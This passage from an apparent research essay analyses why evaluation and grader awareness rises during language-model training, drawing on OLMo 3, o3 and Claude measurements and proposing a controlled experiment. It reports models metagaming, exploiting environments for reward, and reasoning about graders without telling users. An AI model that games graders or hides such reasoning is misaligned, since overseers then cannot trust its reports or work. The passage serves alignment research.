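The drop after preference training is harder to explain. This stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. On the same prompts, 8% of the preferred responses mentioned a test, compared with 1.6% of the rejected ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model learned the lower rate because most preferred responses did not mention a test.

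DPO's update doesn't obviously work that way. Suppose these shares also held at a single branch point where the model makes the remark with probability $\pi$, and every pair had equal weight. The average push on the remark would be

$$(0.08 - \pi) - (0.016 - \pi) = +0.064$$

The model's own frequency cancels out, and the push is positive. Carry-over from other text may have caused the drop, or the equal weights may be too simple. The datasets also came from the recipe for the 7-billion-parameter model, while the RLVR checkpoints came from the 32-billion-parameter model.

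*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports a second measurement of the same stages, using 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark. The table gives the share of responses with at least a weak sign of stated awareness.

| Model | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
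| OLMo 3, 32 billion parameters | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

The drop after preference training does not appear in the larger model, so it may depend on the prompts or the judge. The increase during reinforcement learning is better supported. It is about 1.6-fold in the larger model, close to what Bharadwaj and Kirk found, though the smaller model's increase could be noise.

The rate kept rising after fine-tuning ended, so imitation of the fine-tuning data can't be the whole explanation. Bharadwaj and Kirk cite an earlier comparison by Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute that supports this conclusion. The rate nearly doubled from OLMo 3 to OLMo 3.1, which differs only in having had about three more weeks of RLVR.

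Longer responses or chance could still explain the increase in grader-directed remarks. The judge counted any rollout with at least one such remark, so responses that were 50% longer would raise the share of counted rollouts nearly 1.5-fold even if the rate per token stayed constant. The rates on the five benchmarks also rose and fell together. Bharadwaj and Kirk attribute this to a shared propensity, but a random walk in shared parameters would produce a similar pattern. OLMo 3.1 continued the same training, so it isn't an independent replication.

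The rollouts from the RLVR stage are unreleased, so outside researchers can't calculate the credit that grader-directed sentences received. Bharadwaj and Kirk compared refusals of the same Fortress prompt with and without a remark about testing. Reinforcement learning seemed to strengthen the link between the remark and refusal, but the results varied a lot. Refusal on a safety benchmark also isn't the reward used in training.

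### Grader awareness inside training episodes

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes examples from reinforcement learning episodes in which the prompt never stated that the model was in training or that anyone would grade it. Most came from tasks where the model operated a graphical interface on a bare machine, which may have revealed the training setting.

In one example, an early checkpoint had to schedule a promotional post and keep hashtags out of the post's main text. The model considered what the grader might check, reread the instructions, and listed four requirements. A grader-directed sentence can honestly raise the pass rate in this way. In another example, a user asked the model to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. The model wrote that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date, and did not ask the user about the problem.

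Anthropic found no clear instances of such overt reasoning in the final model. Something must have made the sentences less likely, such as a negative pass-rate gap, a penalty or updates from other text, because a gap that closed during training would have left them in place.

o3 shows how uneven such declines can be. Between the late checkpoint and the released model, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in Log Falsification, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in the impossible coding task. In the scenario about blocked deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. For the large decline, they can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning about oversight or only stopped writing it down.

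Anthropic looked for unwritten reasoning in a sample of tens of thousands of Opus 4.8's training episodes by recording the model's internal activations at 50 random tokens in each. A second network translated the activations into short descriptions, and a classifier flagged those about a grader or scoring rubric. In about 5% of episodes, the classifier flagged a description although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. It labeled 0.5% of all episodes as exploitative, meaning the model was adapting to the grader at the expense of the task, but that figure includes episodes whose prompts did mention grading.

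Anthropic doesn't trust this method to give precise rates, and thinks 5% could be an underestimate because the samples cover so few tokens. If the finding holds, training can strengthen a hidden computation about the grader even when the rollout never mentions a grader, and counting grader-directed sentences would miss this.

The digital agency Digital Applied (2026) summarizes results for the later Claude Fable 5 from coding environments with a high risk of grader gaming. About 24% of training episodes there contained hidden awareness of grading, and 6% were exploitative. The 5% for Opus 4.8 averages over all of its post-training, so the two figures don't show an increase between models. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic also reports that Fable 5 increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and that this could affect its behavior.

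If awareness helped the model find exploits in those environments, the resulting gap in pass rates would produce this pattern. Carry-over between similar coding tasks could also produce it, and frequencies alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Claude Sonnet 5's card provides even weaker evidence. In it, Anthropic reports significantly more stated evaluation awareness than in earlier models, but finished models can differ in their data and every stage of training.

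### The case against reading so much into transcripts

Every count of grader-directed sentences depends on judging whether a sentence concerns the grader or the task, which can be hard to tell. One person who writes a coding task may expect the model to think about how someone will check the code, while another may write the same prompt and consider such thoughts a distraction. The model has only the text, so working out what the writer wants can look like metagaming even when it is ordinary interpretation.

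Some prompts are hard to answer without reasoning about oversight. For example, Schoen and Nitishinskaya include a transcript in which the question is whether a text is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". Part of the increase during training may therefore come from more thorough attempts to interpret strange prompts.

The objection applies most strongly to reading these sentences as a sign of bad intent, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't do. They write that metagaming isn't harmful in itself and that they couldn't read the model's reasons for misaligned actions directly from its chain of thought. They also found no instance of the model adopting a misaligned persona. Højmark and colleagues label their printed transcripts as cherry-picked and rely on the contrastive measurement instead.

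The comments on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* contain a similar dispute. One commenter argues that a model with a hidden long-term goal would probably avoid such an obvious hack, so the late checkpoint must be close to a model that simply seeks reward in the current episode. Another replies that the reasoning is too convoluted to support that conclusion, and that the best description of the model is "we can't tell what it is". The answer doesn't affect credit assignment, because the update doesn't depend on why the model wrote a token.

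Ambiguous categories matter for measuring the trend. In o3, words such as "watchers" changed meaning during training, and finding them took extensive manual review. A judge that recognizes one checkpoint's vocabulary better than another's could exaggerate or hide an increase. Internal measures of awareness can't easily replace counts of stated awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compared stated awareness with an internal measure of whether a prompt looked like an evaluation, and found almost no relation between the two across individual prompts.

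### The missing experiment

None of these records combines logged rewards with a controlled change to the training method. An experiment with both could separate most of the explanations. The developers would save regular checkpoints and every rollout with its reward, advantage and token probabilities. At each checkpoint, they would mark the grader-directed sentences and measure their pass-rate gaps as in the insertion and removal tests, but using the training grader.

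A positive gap would show that the sentences received credit, but not that the credit was large enough to explain the increase. To test that, the developers need a comparison group, such as sentences about input formats that don't mention tests. If grader-directed sentences gained much more probability than these sentences despite similar frequencies and gaps, something besides direct credit must have contributed.

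They would also repeat the run from the same starting model, changing one thing at a time:

| Main cause of the increase | Pass-rate gap during training | Loss divided by a constant instead of each rollout's length | Different random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real benefit | Positive | Increase remains | Increase recurs |
| Carry-over | Near zero on the affected tasks | Increase remains, unless length bias caused it elsewhere | Increase recurs |
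| Length bias | Near zero | Increase mostly disappears | Increase recurs |
| Chance drift | Near zero | Direction varies | Direction varies |

Five seeds would be a reasonable minimum. If drift were equally likely to be upward or downward, all five runs would show an increase only one time in 32.

Changing the KL penalty would provide another check. With the K1 estimator in the reward and $\beta = 0.1$, an increase caused only by drift should mostly disappear, while one caused by a real benefit should remain, but only up to the ceiling the penalty sets. A tenfold increase like o3's would fit under that ceiling only on prompts the reference model passed at most about 10% of the time. On easier prompts, an increase that large would mean that training had overshot the optimum or that something besides reward had caused it.

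To measure carry-over directly, the developers could exclude the tokens in grader-directed sentences from the update. In the running example, this removes 16.2 of the 18 units of push on the sentence. The rest comes from rollouts that don't contain the sentence. If the sentences still became nearly as common, updates from other text would be the likely cause. The test works best when the baseline is close to the value at the branch point. Otherwise, the remaining rollouts push the sentence up or down even if it has no effect on reward.

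Researchers could start with the released OLMo 3 RLVR checkpoints, which would take less compute than a full training run. They could sample new rollouts from each checkpoint on the training prompts, grade them, and measure the pass-rate gap. The new rollouts would estimate the same averages as those that trained the model. A gap near zero at every checkpoint would count strongly against direct credit, while a positive gap would justify repeating the training run with different settings.
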